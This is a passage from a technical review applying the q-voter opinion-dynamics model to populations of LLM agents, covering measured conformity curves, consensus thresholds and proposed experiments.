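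Opposition to a small panel has much the same effect as independence. An agent that opposes a single peer pulls the population back by p(2x − 1), twice the pull of independent choice. The threshold can also fall as the conformity panel grows, as it does under independence. If the opposition panel stays at two, enlarging the conformity panel from three to four lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.20. Enlarging both panels from three to four instead raises it from 0.333 to 0.375. Anyone who varies q in an experiment would therefore need to know whether rejection depends on the whole panel or only on part of it.

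Abramiuk-Szurlej and colleagues tested their results on random networks of 500,000 agents with an average of 50 or 150 neighbours each. To detect hysteresis, they started some runs from consensus and others from an even split. With conformity panels of ten agents and anticonformity panels of four, the two kinds of run ended in different states over a range of p. When both panels had ten agents, the runs ended in the same state. The pair approximation, a standard method that tracks pairs of neighbours instead of single agents, wrongly predicted hysteresis in this second case.

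### More than two options

Adding a third option can make a gradual transition sudden, even when the panel size q is small. *Discontinuous phase transitions in the multi-state noisy q-voter model* (2020) reports that when agents can choose independently and have more than two options, the transition is discontinuous for every q above 1.

With three options and panels of two, assume that independent agents choose each option with probability 1/3. A leading option with share x, whose two rivals are equally popular, is then in balance when x(1 − x) = 2p/(3(1 − p)). As p falls to 0.25, the even three-way split becomes unstable and the leading option's share jumps to 67%. If p then rises, that share shrinks gradually to 50% at about p = 0.273, where it drops abruptly back to the even split. With two options and the same panels, the transition is continuous and occurs at p = 0.333. The two-option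 thresholds therefore don't apply to an experiment that offers agents three options, or two options and the chance to abstain.

Under independence, permanent roles remove discontinuous transitions when there are two options, but only weaken them when there are more. *Switching from a continuous to discontinuous phase transition under the quenched disorder* (2021) found the opposite effect under anticonformity with three or more options. There, the transition is continuous when agents anticonform at random, but permanent anticonformists make it discontinuous when q is 2 or more. This was unexpected because permanent differences between the parts of a physical system usually smooth transitions out.

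That result came from fully mixed populations. Lipiecki and Sznajd-Weron (2025) checked whether it holds on networks in *When Heterogeneity Drives Hysteresis*. They simulated three options with panels of two and three on networks of up to five million agents, including some where a few agents have very many neighbours. Permanent anticonformists produced a jump and clear hysteresis on every network. Random anticonformity produced little or no hysteresis. With permanent anticonformists, the calculated range of hysteresis widened as the average number of neighbours rose from 16 to 150, so the effect should be clearest in a population where every agent can see every other.

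## How do LLM agents respond to the stances of their peers?

Every threshold derived so far depends on an assumed rule for how a single agent responds to its peers. In the original q-voter model, only a unanimous panel persuades an agent, and an agent whose panel is split usually keeps its own stance. Researchers can test whether an LLM agent follows this rule by measuring its response curve, the probability that it states A as a function of the share of its visible peers who hold A.

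### The majority force

The most detailed response curves come from an experiment in which each agent reads a list of everyone else's stances. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) first described it in *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, and the final version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. The prompt refers to the other agents as "your friends" and contains no instruction to agree with anyone.

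The two stances were the letters k and z. Models choose some letters slightly more often than others, so the program swapped the meanings of k and z with probability 1/2 at every update. This cancels a small bias but not a large one. When the researchers tried "yes" and "no", the averaged curve didn't rise steadily, and agents often went against a unanimous list.

Suppose a model's preference shifts its response curve sideways. Swapping the labels then averages two curves shifted in opposite directions, and the average is flatter at an even split than either curve is at its own midpoint. If the original steepness is 3 (on the scale defined below), a shift of 0.1 lowers the measured steepness to about 2.7, and a shift of 0.5 lowers it to about 0.5. A model with a strong preference would therefore appear unresponsive to its peers.

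De Marzo and colleagues tested ten models: GPT-3.5 Turbo (version 1106), GPT-4 (0613), GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), GPT-4o (May 2024), Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and Llama 3 70B. For nine of them, the replies closely followed

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where P(m) is the probability of stating A and m is the collective opinion, from −1 to +1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that also runs from −1 to +1. The single parameter β is the majority force, which sets how steeply the curve rises at an even split. An agent with β = 0 tosses a coin, and one with a very large β always sides with the majority, however small.

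| Peers holding A | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 51% | 52% | 54% | 58% |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 83% |
| 75% | 62% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 100% | 73% | 88% | 98% | 99.9% |

Near an even split, an agent with β = 1 behaves like one that copies a single random peer. If 52% of its peers hold A, it states A 52% of the time. An agent exaggerates small leads when β is above 1 and dampens them when β is below 1, which is why β = 1 is the threshold for a very large population.

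GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, with no measurable majority force and a slight lean against small majorities. Claude 3 Haiku followed the majority weakly, while the GPT-4 models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus followed it more strongly. Across the models, β in groups of 50 correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and language understanding. Its correlation with the amount of text a model can take in at once was weaker, at 0.49, and not statistically significant.

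The tanh curve differs from the q-voter rule most clearly when the panel is split. The next table compares them for five peers, with the q-voter noise level ε set to 0.1.

| Peers holding A | q-voter agent holding B states A | q-voter agent holding A states A | Agent with β = 2 states A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 1 of 5 | 10% | 90% | 8% |
| 2 of 5 | 10% | 90% | 31% |
| 3 of 5 | 10% | 90% | 69% |
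| 4 of 5 | 10% | 90% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

A q-voter agent responds the same way to every split panel of peers, and its response jumps only when the panel is unanimous for either stance. An LLM agent's response changes most when the panel is close to evenly split. An LLM agent also has a small chance of going against a unanimous panel, so a group of them can leave consensus after reaching it. The simulations don't show this because they stop as soon as everyone agrees.

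The curve is fairly robust for the stronger models. Changing the pair of letters made no difference to GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes a model's replies more random, had no substantial effect. Rewording the prompt mattered more. Two of five versions gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve that tanh fits badly, and one version had a similar but weaker effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The majority force therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

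In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tanh shape persists when the stances have meaning. They used nine models and 100 pairs of real positions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. The same curve fitted almost all combinations once they added a sideways shift for the model's own preference. After rescaling, the results for different models and group sizes fell on one curve. This supports the tanh shape, though β could still vary with group size.

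None of these agents has a memory or anything to gain from its choice. De Marzo called this a limitation but also a way to measure conformity in its purest form, in an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*. He expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier, but these experiments don't test that.

### Why longer lists weaken the response

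The majority force, β, falls as groups grow. De Marzo and colleagues started with 10 agents and enlarged the group until β was clearly below 1 or the group reached 1,000. β fell to about 1 at a few tens of agents for the less capable models, but was still well above 1 at 1,000 agents for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This gives each model a critical group size, beyond which its agents are unlikely to reach full agreement in a reasonable time. The 2024 version of the study placed it where β falls to 1, at about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B and 150 for GPT-4o. The revised version uses a stricter condition, because a population with β just above 1 has a lasting majority but also many dissenters. When β is large, each agent states the minority stance with probability of about e^(−2β), so a population of N has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time. Chance can easily remove the last dissenter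 if there is only about one, which happens when

β = ½ ln N.

Full agreement therefore requires a β of about 2.0 among 50 agents and 3.5 among 1,000. Under this condition, the critical sizes fall to about 30 for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, and GPT-4 Turbo's is about 1,000. Calculated from these sizes, β was about 1.7 for Llama 3 70B in a group of 30, 2.2 for GPT-4o in a group of 80, and 3.5 for GPT-4 Turbo in a group of 1,000.

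The press release on AlphaGalileo compares these sizes with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can supposedly maintain relationships. The comparison is loose because Dunbar's number concerns social ties built up over years, while an LLM agent reads a new list of peers at each update and keeps no memory of them between updates.

A physical magnet that follows the tanh law has a fixed β, so its critical point doesn't depend on how many atoms it contains. The tanh law alone therefore doesn't explain why β falls as the number of agents grows. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the fall to the difficulty of detecting a weak majority in a long list. The paper repeated the measurement with the original prompt on six models, most of them newer. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 sided with the majority so reliably that the fitted β reached its upper limit at every group size.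 DeepSeek's β stayed near 1.9. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B became less responsive as the list grew.

| Model | β falls to 1 (2024 preprint) | Full agreement becomes unlikely (revised version) | β falls to 1 (2026 reanalysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 50 | about 30 | about 1,600 (Llama 3.3) |
| GPT-4o | about 150 | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | above 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |

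The first and last columns use the same criterion, so they should roughly agree when they cover the same model, but they differ by a factor of six for GPT-4o. The reanalysis acknowledges that its method overestimates β in small groups, and it doesn't claim to reproduce the original sizes. Its better-supported result is that some models have a finite critical size and others apparently have none.

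To test the explanation, the reanalysis added one sentence to the prompt giving the number of peers on each side. GPT-4o's majority force then stopped falling with group size, while DeepSeek's stayed flat. The extra sentence also makes the prompt longer and draws attention to the totals, but it is hard to see why either would change GPT-4o's result and not DeepSeek's.

Yet models can find the majority in a long list if asked. De Marzo and colleagues gave the same ten models (with a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo) a sequence of k's and z's and asked which letter was more frequent. When the split was random, every model was right at least 94% of the time. With 501 letters and splits between 40:60 and 60:40, accuracy ranged from 71.5% for Claude 2.0 to 93% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had ignored its "friends" altogether, scored 80%.

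If counting errors follow a tanh curve, 71.5% accuracy over that range of splits corresponds to a majority force (β) of about 5, and 80% to about 8. Even the least accurate model could therefore count well enough for a majority force far above 1. Similarly, in the reanalysis, when GPT-4o was asked only which opinion was more common, its response stayed equally sharp as the list grew. The two studies are consistent if the weaker models can count a long list but don't do so reliably when asked only which opinion they want to support. They don't need to count when the prompt gives the totals.

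The reanalysis also raises doubts about the tanh curve itself. Agents joined a 75:25 majority every time at every group size, and only their response to weaker majorities deteriorated as groups grew. The tanh curve predicts that an agent would join a 75:25 majority only 87% of the time at β = 1.9 and 73% at β = 1. If a model barely responds to a 52:48 majority in a long list but always follows a 75:25 one, its response curve is shallow in the middle and steeper further out. Fitting tanh would hide this shape, which could make a transition abrupt.

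Panels in the q-voter model rarely have more than ten members, and a list of five stances is easy to read, so none of this should matter much for an experiment that varies q. But β measured on a list of 500 stances can't simply be applied to a panel of five.

### Does one dissenter break the effect?

The unanimity rule is based on experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people often repeated a group's obviously wrong answer, but did so much less often when they had a single ally. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted these experiments for twelve open models that can process images. Each model read the answers of other "participants", then judged which of two lines, colours or boxes of dots matched a reference. The researchers kept only images that the model always judged correctly alone, and measured how the probability of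 the wrong answer changed as they added participants who gave it.

Most models became steadily more likely to give the wrong answer as the group grew to ten, and some eventually did so almost every time. A few larger models levelled off after three or four participants, as people do. In the q-voter rule two unanimous peers are as persuasive as ten, so it doesn't describe most of these models. A tanh curve with a fixed β also fails, because it depends only on the share of peers on each side, and the peers were always unanimous. Together with the list experiments, this suggests that adding peers strengthens their influence in small groups and weakens it in long lists, though the two kinds of task are too different to combine the results into one curve.

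The researchers then let some participants give the correct answer, a test they report only for Qwen2.5 32B on the colour task. Conformity fell markedly when 20% of the answers were correct (one ally in a group of five) and almost disappeared when half were. The first result seems to support the unanimity rule, but the size of the majority also mattered, since a four-to-one majority had more influence than an even split.

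A smooth curve can also produce a large drop from a single ally. The model's own view of the image shifts its response curve toward the correct answer. With β = 3 and a shift of 0.8, values chosen only for illustration, an agent facing ten wrong answers out of ten errs 77% of the time. The error rate falls to 50% with one ally, 23% with two, and 8% with three. The second ally lowers it as much as the first. Under a unanimity rule, the first ally would account for the whole drop, so comparing the effects of the first and second allies would be a better test than checking whether one ally helps.

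In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) varied how many of ten peers disagreed with Gemini 1.5 Flash, in steps of one. They told the model that it had previously answered "Yes" or "No" to a question, such as whether the country should support green energy, and what percentage of its peers had answered the opposite. The model then gave a final answer. Because the prompt stated the percentage, the model did not have to count its peers' answers.

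The probability that an agent changed its answer followed an S-shaped curve as more of its peers disagreed. On green energy, the researchers compared five types of question and two starting answers. In nine of the ten combinations, Gemini changed its answer more often than not once 62% to 85% of its peers disagreed. It therefore usually gave way with one of its ten peers still on its side, and in several cases with three. In the tenth combination, where peers pushed Gemini to report a positive feeling after it had answered "No", the halfway point was 92.5%, so it usually kept its answer against nine opposing peers and changed it against ten. The same model can thus behave like a majority follower on one question and nearly like a q-voter agent, which requires unanimity, on another.

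GPT-4o-mini, tested on fewer questions, typically changed its answer when only 40% to 50% of its peers disagreed. No rule based on unanimity could explain this. Simple majority-following couldn't either, because at the lower end of that range most of its peers agreed with it.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two other studies that help explain when peers have more influence. Zhu and colleagues showed models a majority answer after they had given their own. The models could follow the majority whether their first answer was right or wrong, and did so more when they were uncertain. Weng and colleagues tested groups of models on reasoning problems and found that larger majorities and longer interaction may increase conformity. Neither result requires the majority to be unanimous.

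Bellina and colleagues also found an effect of uncertainty. Qwen2.5 32B conformed more when the colours were harder to tell apart, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between difficulty and conformity. Across all the models, difficulty predicted conformity, but the model's confidence in the correct answer didn't.

### What the agent's own stance changes

The list prompt leaves out the agent's current stance, which a q-voter agent needs when its panel is split. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's prompt includes it, and this makes a large difference. The table gives the level of peer disagreement at which Gemini changed its answer half the time.

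| Type of question about green energy | Starting from "Yes" | Starting from "No" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 84.9% | 63.1% | 74.0% |
| Beliefs | 68.9% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Attitudes | 62.9% | 92.5% | 77.7% |
| Opinions | 80.1% | 61.9% | 71.0% |
| Intentions | 76.5% | 84.0% | 80.3% |

The average column, calculated here from the other two, separates attachment to an earlier answer from a preference for "Yes" or "No". If the earlier answer had no effect, the two halfway points would average 50%, whatever the model's preference. The averages are all between 68% and 81%, so Gemini tended to keep its earlier answer in every category. The difference between the two halfway points shows a preference for "Yes" on values and opinions, for "No" on attitudes and intentions, and almost no preference on beliefs.

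This reluctance partly supports the q-voter model, in which an agent keeps its stance when its panel is split. Gemini usually kept its answer when six out of ten peers disagreed, but it usually gave way at higher levels of disagreement, even when the panel was still split. GPT-4o-mini, with halfway points of 40% to 50%, showed no such reluctance, so reminding an agent of its stance doesn't always make it tend to keep that stance.

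Bito and colleagues used a set-up even closer to the q-voter model. An agent in a meeting of 20 votes on whether to display an apple or a banana. The prompt assigns it a private preference and says that it has informally asked a few of the others, all of whom prefer the other fruit. These peers are in effect a unanimous opposing panel drawn from a larger population, and the q-voter rule without noise predicts that the agent will always switch. With four peers and a public vote, Llama 3.1 70B did so every time. Llama 3.1 8B showed little tendency to switch under any condition tested. Since the peers never disagreed with each other, the experiment measures how often agents switch when their peers are unanimous, but not how a dissenter would affect them.

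### The same panel under a different prompt

Bito and colleagues tested whether models conform only because their peers seem well informed or also because others are watching. They ran the fruit vote 120 times for each condition and number of peers, changing one sentence to make the ballot secret or public. With four peers, four of the six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B) conformed more when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to publicity alone, but conformed much more when told that the vote would count in its performance review. Bellina and colleagues found the same tendency in most of their twelve models, using 100 pairs of sentences stating that the answer would be either shared with the other participants or kept private.

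Conformity also depends on how the prompt describes the peers. Bellina and colleagues found that it was about 15% higher on average when the prompt called the participants scientists, judges or police officers than when it used a neutral label, and lower when it called them children or chatbots. Assigning the model to the same arbitrary group as the participants, rather than a different one, raised conformity by up to 60%. Bito and colleagues found that four of their six models followed a single speaker more often if the prompt showed others endorsing that speaker in earlier meetings. The q-voter model, by contrast, gives every panel member equal weight.

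The list experiment calls the other agents "friends", although they are copies of the same language model. If agents conform less to peers described as chatbots, a population whose agents know that their peers are language models could have a lower majority force β than the published curves suggest. To predict how such a population will behave, an experimenter therefore has to measure the agents' response with the exact prompt they will later receive, including how it describes the peers, whether it mentions the agent's own stance and whether it says that others will see the reply.

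## What threshold follows from the way LLM agents respond?

Once an experimenter has measured a response curve, its slope at an even split determines whether a population of such agents can stay divided. Let P(x) be the probability that an agent states A when a share x of the population holds A. Suppose that the agent doesn't know its own current stance, as in the list experiments of De Marzo and colleagues. On average, each round replaces stances of which a share x were A with replies of which a share P(x) are A. The share therefore changes per round by

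v(x) = P(x) − x.

If the agents favour neither stance, P(1/2) is 1/2 and an even split has no drift. If A leads 51 to 49, the lead grows when 51.5% of the replies are A and shrinks when only 50.5% are. An even split is therefore unstable when the slope of P at x = 1/2 is above 1. For the tanh curve, that slope equals the majority force β, so the test reproduces the threshold of β = 1 for agents who read the whole list.

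The results below are new calculations unless a source is named. They assume that agents have no built-in preference, that each panel is a fresh random draw from the whole population, and that β doesn't depend on the panel size q. The last assumption is the weakest, because β changes with the length of the list for some models.

The test is slightly different when an agent's response depends on its own current stance. Let f(x) be the probability that an agent switches when a share x of its peers disagree with it. When a share x > 1/2 of agents hold stance A, its lead grows if f(x)/x is larger than f(1 − x)/(1 − x). The even split is therefore unstable if the chance of switching rises more than proportionally with the opposition. For example, if opposition rises by a tenth, from 50% to 55%, the chance of switching has to rise by more than a tenth.

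Halving an agent's probability of switching at every level of opposition slows the population to half its speed but doesn't change whether the agent passes this test. So the reluctance to change that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured in Gemini doesn't in itself keep a population divided. A switching probability that is low at 50% opposition and reaches one half at 70% or 80% rises much more than proportionally with opposition.

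A population that mixes several models is easy to analyse if the agents aren't shown their own stance. Such an agent moves from B to A with probability P and from A to B with probability 1 − P. These probabilities add up to 1, so the agents meet the condition of Jędrzejewski and Mendes under which only average behaviour matters. If half the agents have β = 2.5 and the other half pick A or B with equal probability, the average slope is 1.25 and the population leaves the even split.

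### Unanimity and simple majority

Suppose each agent picks its stance by coin toss with probability p and otherwise responds to a panel of q peers. Under the unanimity rule, it adopts the panel's stance only if all q agree, and otherwise keeps its own. Under the majority rule, it adopts whichever stance most of the panel holds. The tanh curve becomes the majority rule when β is very large.

For an odd panel, the slope of the majority rule at an even split is

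S = q × C(q − 1, (q − 1)/2) / 2^(q−1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The coin tosses multiply this slope by 1 − p, so the threshold is p* = 1 − 1/S. The unanimity column uses the formula for independence from 2012.

| q | p* with unanimity | p* with simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| 7 | 0.086 | 0.543 |
| 9 | 0.030 | 0.594 |

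Larger panels make agreement more robust when agents follow the panel's majority, because a larger panel's majority more often matches that of the whole population. They make agreement less robust when agents respond only to a unanimous panel.

With three peers, the two rules have the same threshold and the same drift at every x, (1 − p)x(1 − x)(2x − 1) − p(x − 1/2). They differ only in that panels split two to one can convert agents under the majority rule. Such panels turn B agents to A at a rate of (1 − x) × 3x²(1 − x), and A agents to B at a rate of x × 3x(1 − x)². Both rates equal 3x²(1 − x)², so they cancel. If an experiment with three peers records only the population's share, its results can't distinguish a q-voter agent from a majority follower, however many agents it uses.

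Records of how often individual agents switch would distinguish the unanimity rule from the majority rule. In an evenly split population without coin tosses, an agent switches in one out of eight updates under unanimity and one out of two under the majority rule.

An experiment with three peers can't distinguish independence from anticonformity either, because their thresholds also meet at q = 3, as *Nonlinear q-voter model involving nonconformity on networks* (2023) notes. If the threshold rises as panels get larger, the cause could be either majority-following or anticonformity, so the experimenter has to know whether the noise comes from independence or anticonformity.

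Five peers separate unanimity from majority-following clearly. At p = 0.3, with 60% of a large population holding A, the changes per 1,000 updates are:

| At p = 0.3 and q = 5 | Unanimity | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| A's net gain from following panels | 17.5 | 57.8 |
| A's net loss to coin tosses | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Overall change for A | −12.5 | +27.8 |

The population drifts back to an even split under unanimity, while under the majority rule it settles at about 82% A.

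### How much a single dissenter matters

The threshold q-voter model lies between these two rules. In it, an agent changes its stance if at least r of its q peers oppose it. Vieira and Anteneodo (2018), in *Threshold q-voter model*, combined this rule with the original model's noise ε, which they applied to split panels with fewer than r opponents. At q = 3, they found the same kind of transition whether r is 2 or 3. The threshold is ε = 1/3 in both cases because of the same cancellation.

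With coin tosses as the noise, panels of seven give these thresholds:

| Opposing peers needed, out of seven | p* |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.543 |
| 4 | 0.543 |

Allowing one dissenter quadruples the noise level up to which agreement persists. The last two rows have equal thresholds because the narrowest majority, four to three, converts as many agents in one direction as in the other. For the same reason, needing four out of five gives the same threshold as needing three out of five.

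Gemini usually switched to the majority's stance even when one of its ten peers still agreed with it, so the unanimity formula would probably understate how much noise Gemini agents could tolerate and still agree. It is worth measuring whether a model's agents need full unanimity or only near-unanimity before applying the q-voter thresholds to them.

### The tanh curve on a small panel

LLM agents follow majorities less reliably than the majority rule assumes, at least when β is moderate. Suppose an agent applies the tanh curve to the q peers it has drawn. If k of them hold A, it states A with probability ½[1 + tanh(β(2k − q)/q)]. Averaging over all possible panels gives the slope at an even split:

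S = 2^(−q) × Σ C(q, k)(2k − q) tanh(β(2k − q)/q),

with the sum running over k from 0 to q. The even split is unstable if S is above 1.

With one peer, the slope S is tanh β, which never reaches 1. The agent copies a random peer's stance but sometimes miscopies it, so any lead one stance has over the other always fades. Two peers give the same slope. If they agree, the second adds nothing, and if they disagree, the agent picks a stance at random with equal odds.

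Requiring two peers to be unanimous does produce a majority when p is below 1/3, because the q-voter agent keeps its own stance when its peers disagree. Its stance therefore counts as a third vote. In general, an agent that counts its own stance as one vote in a simple majority behaves, on average, like one that ignores its own stance and consults one more peer.

This equation is already known in the physics of magnets. The Ising model represents a magnet as many atoms, each pointing up or down. Atoms tend to align with their neighbours, but temperature disrupts the alignment. In *Oscillating hysteresis in the q-neighbor Ising model*, Jędrzejewski, Chmiel and Sznajd-Weron (2015) borrowed an idea from the q-voter model and made each atom respond to q others drawn at random. Their 2017 paper, *Kinetic Ising models with various single-spin flip dynamics*, compares several update rules. One of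 them, heat-bath dynamics, is exactly the tanh curve applied to q peers, with β equal to q divided by the temperature. Their equation for the critical temperature is the condition S = 1. They also quote a formula for networks in which each atom keeps the same q random neighbours, which gives a critical β of (q/2) ln[q/(q − 2)].

| q | β needed with fresh panels | β needed with fixed random neighbours |
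|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | no value is enough | no value is enough |
| 3 | 1.43 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.12 |

The threshold falls toward 1 as panels grow, the opposite of what the q-voter model with independence predicts. It is higher for small panels because they are noisy samples of the population. Three peers drawn from an evenly split population can't be evenly split, so the agent always responds to a fairly strong majority, where the tanh curve is flatter.

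Cozzo (2026), in *Neither graphs nor hypergraphs*, treats sampling more generally and finds that panel size matters only when an agent's chance of switching isn't proportional to the share of its panel that disagrees. For a curve like tanh, the full distribution of panel sizes matters, not just their average, so an experiment in which some agents see three peers and others see seven isn't equivalent to one in which every agent sees five.

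At β = 1.2, the slope is 0.99 with five peers and 1.01 with six. A large population therefore stays divided with panels of five, but settles at about 62% for one stance with panels of six. (The share would be 83% if the agents read the whole list.) In practice, the two populations would be hard to tell apart unless they had far more than 1,000 agents. With six peers, a small lead takes about 66 rounds to double, and with five, chance alone regularly produces splits of 60 to 40 among 1,000 agents.

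For panels of three, two measured numbers are enough to apply the test. If an unbiased agent sides with a unanimous panel with probability P3 and with a two-to-one majority with probability P2, the even split is unstable when

P3 + P2 > 5/3.

For a group to converge on one stance, agents that follow unanimous panels 98% of the time must therefore follow two-to-one panels at least 69% of the time. This holds whether or not a tanh curve fits the responses, as long as the agents ignore their own stance.

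### Why one curve gives a gradual onset and another a jump

The slope at an even split determines when a lead starts to grow, and the rest of the curve determines where it stops. The population settles where the curve crosses the diagonal from above on a graph of P(x) against x. The tanh curve is steepest in the middle and flattens on both sides, so when β is just above 1, it crosses the diagonal again soon after 50%. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* gives the size of the resulting majority as m ≈ √(3(β − 1)). The majority grows from zero as β rises above 1, but it grows quickly, and solving the equation exactly gives a split of about 69 to 31 at β = 1.05.

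Averaging over sampled panels doesn't change this. For heat-bath dynamics, Jędrzejewski and colleagues found a gradual transition at every panel size they examined.

With six or more peers, the unanimity rule's curve bends in the opposite direction, which is why independence then produces a jump. With q = 7, the chance that all seven peers hold A is 0.8% in an evenly divided population, 2.8% when 60% hold A, and 8.2% when 70% do.

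Nowak and Sznajd-Weron (2019), in *Homogeneous symmetrical threshold model with nonconformity*, isolated the cause by letting every agent consult the whole population. The transition under independence is gradual if a simple majority is enough to persuade an agent, but it is a jump with hysteresis if agents require more than that. For example, if agents require 60%, neither camp is large enough near an even split, so nobody conforms and the coin tosses of independent agents preserve the division. Once one camp reaches 60%, every agent that isn't tossing a coin joins it.

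A small panel may show 60% agreement when the population doesn't, so a jump requires a stricter rule when panels are small. Nyczka, Byrka and colleagues (2018) found in *Conformity in numbers* that, in their threshold model with both kinds of noise, a jump is possible only if agents require agreement from at least 8 of 10 peers, 11 of 15, or about 30 of 50. For panels of seven under independence, a jump occurs if agents require all seven to agree, but not if they require only six.

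The same contrast appears with the original model's noise. At ε = 0.3, a population whose agents need four unanimous peers stays evenly split. If three opposing peers out of four are enough, about 91% of agents end up on one side. Vieira and Anteneodo simulated this case with 1,500 agents and saw one stance dominate without full consensus. The majority grows gradually as ε falls below 0.39 and includes every agent at 0.25.

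How agents respond to a tie can matter as much as how they respond to a majority. In the rule that Jędrzejewski and colleagues used in 2015, an agent always switches if at least half of its panel disagrees with it, and otherwise switches with a probability that falls as more of the panel agrees with it. The transition is gradual with three peers and sudden with four or more. The 2017 paper varied the chance of switching on a tie. With four peers, the transition is gradual if that chance is below 11/15, or about 73%, and sudden if it is above. An LLM agent's response to a two-to-two panel is easy to measure, but few experimenters would think to report it separately.

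The shape of the curve away from the middle also casts doubt on the conclusion in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* that consensus exists only if β is above 1. This is true of the tanh curve, but not of agents who always join a 75:25 majority, as those in the paper's own measurements did. For such agents P(0.75) is 1, well above the diagonal, so a population that starts at 75% A will keep moving toward A. If β is also below 1, an even split is stable too. Such a population would have the two stable states of a discontinuous transition, even though each agent just follows the majority and struggles with long lists.

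### How to test the rules directly

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published the direct test, in which an experimenter varies q and the noise for LLM agents and compares the outcome with these thresholds. Several experiments come close:

- *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the number of neighbours each agent sees from two to six, but scores the groups on accuracy and speed and doesn't look for a threshold.
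- *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measures how the chance of sharing a post depends on both the number of neighbours and the number who have shared it. Sharing can't be undone there, so the population has no even split that could become unstable.
- Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how often agents adopt a claim and how often they retain it, which is what the test for agents with a stance of their own requires. They always described the peers as a group of ten.
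- *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) has perhaps the most suitable prompt. Its agents choose between meaningless five-letter labels after reading the last H labels they have heard, with no mention of agreement or reward. That list is in effect a panel of H peers, though only one entry changes at a time, so successive panels overlap.

A direct test could use this kind of prompt with a fresh panel at every update. The program would show the agent q stances in random order, swap the labels at random and, with probability p, replace the agent's reply with a coin toss. This ensures that the added noise is independence. At p = 0.2, panels of three and seven are enough to distinguish three rules. The last row uses β = 1.9, roughly the value that *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* measured for DeepSeek on longer lists.

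| Rule, at p = 0.2 | Three peers | Seven peers |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, own stance kept otherwise | 85% majority | even split |
| Simple majority | 85% majority | 90% majority |
| Tanh curve with β = 1.9 | even split | 76% majority |

Testing only panels of five would be a mistake, because two very different kinds of agent would give nearly the same result. For panels of five, the threshold is p = 0.20 if agents follow the unanimity rule and p = 0.22 if they follow the tanh curve with β = 1.9.

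About 1,000 agents should be enough for these settings. With that many, random swings would usually leave the larger camp below 60% even in the noisiest divided population, the tanh agents with three peers. With 100 agents, those swings could be mistaken for a majority. The majority forms most slowly among tanh agents with seven peers, but its lead still grows by about 11% per round, so 100 rounds are ample. A run of this size needs about 80,000 model replies, excluding updates decided by coin toss.

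Simulation can make other settings easier to explore. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents using tables of response probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four models. Such a table would be short for a panel of seven, which has only eight possible compositions. The experimenter could compute the threshold from it and publish the prediction before running live agents. The live run is still necessary because a simulation built from the table can't show whether the table left something out.

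Three further runs would test particular assumptions:

- **Starting state.** With seven peers and p = 0.1, runs should start both from an even split and from consensus. Under unanimity they should end near 50% and 91%, whereas the other two rules lead to the same majority from either start. A missing gap isn't proof of a gradual transition, though. In the 2015 Ising model, simulations with 100,000 atoms showed no hysteresis at q = 5 even though the equations prove a jump.
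- **Own stance.** With two peers and p = 0.2, agents who don't know their own stance should stay divided. If the prompt states it and they use it to break ties, about 85% should end up on one side.
- **Fixed coin-tossers.** Instead of replacing a random fifth of all replies, the program could make the same fifth of agents toss coins throughout. With seven peers, this should turn the even split under unanimity into a majority of about 90%. It should change nothing for agents who don't know their own stance.

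## Do LLM populations pass from disorder to agreement at a threshold?

Most experiments on this question add noise by raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's replies are. Temperature isn't equivalent to the noise in any version of the q-voter model, so a threshold in one can't be treated as a threshold in the other.

### Sampling temperature as noise

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The program divides the scores by the temperature T before converting them. If A scores higher than B by d, and no other reply is likely, the agent states A with probability

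1/(1 + e^(−d/T)).

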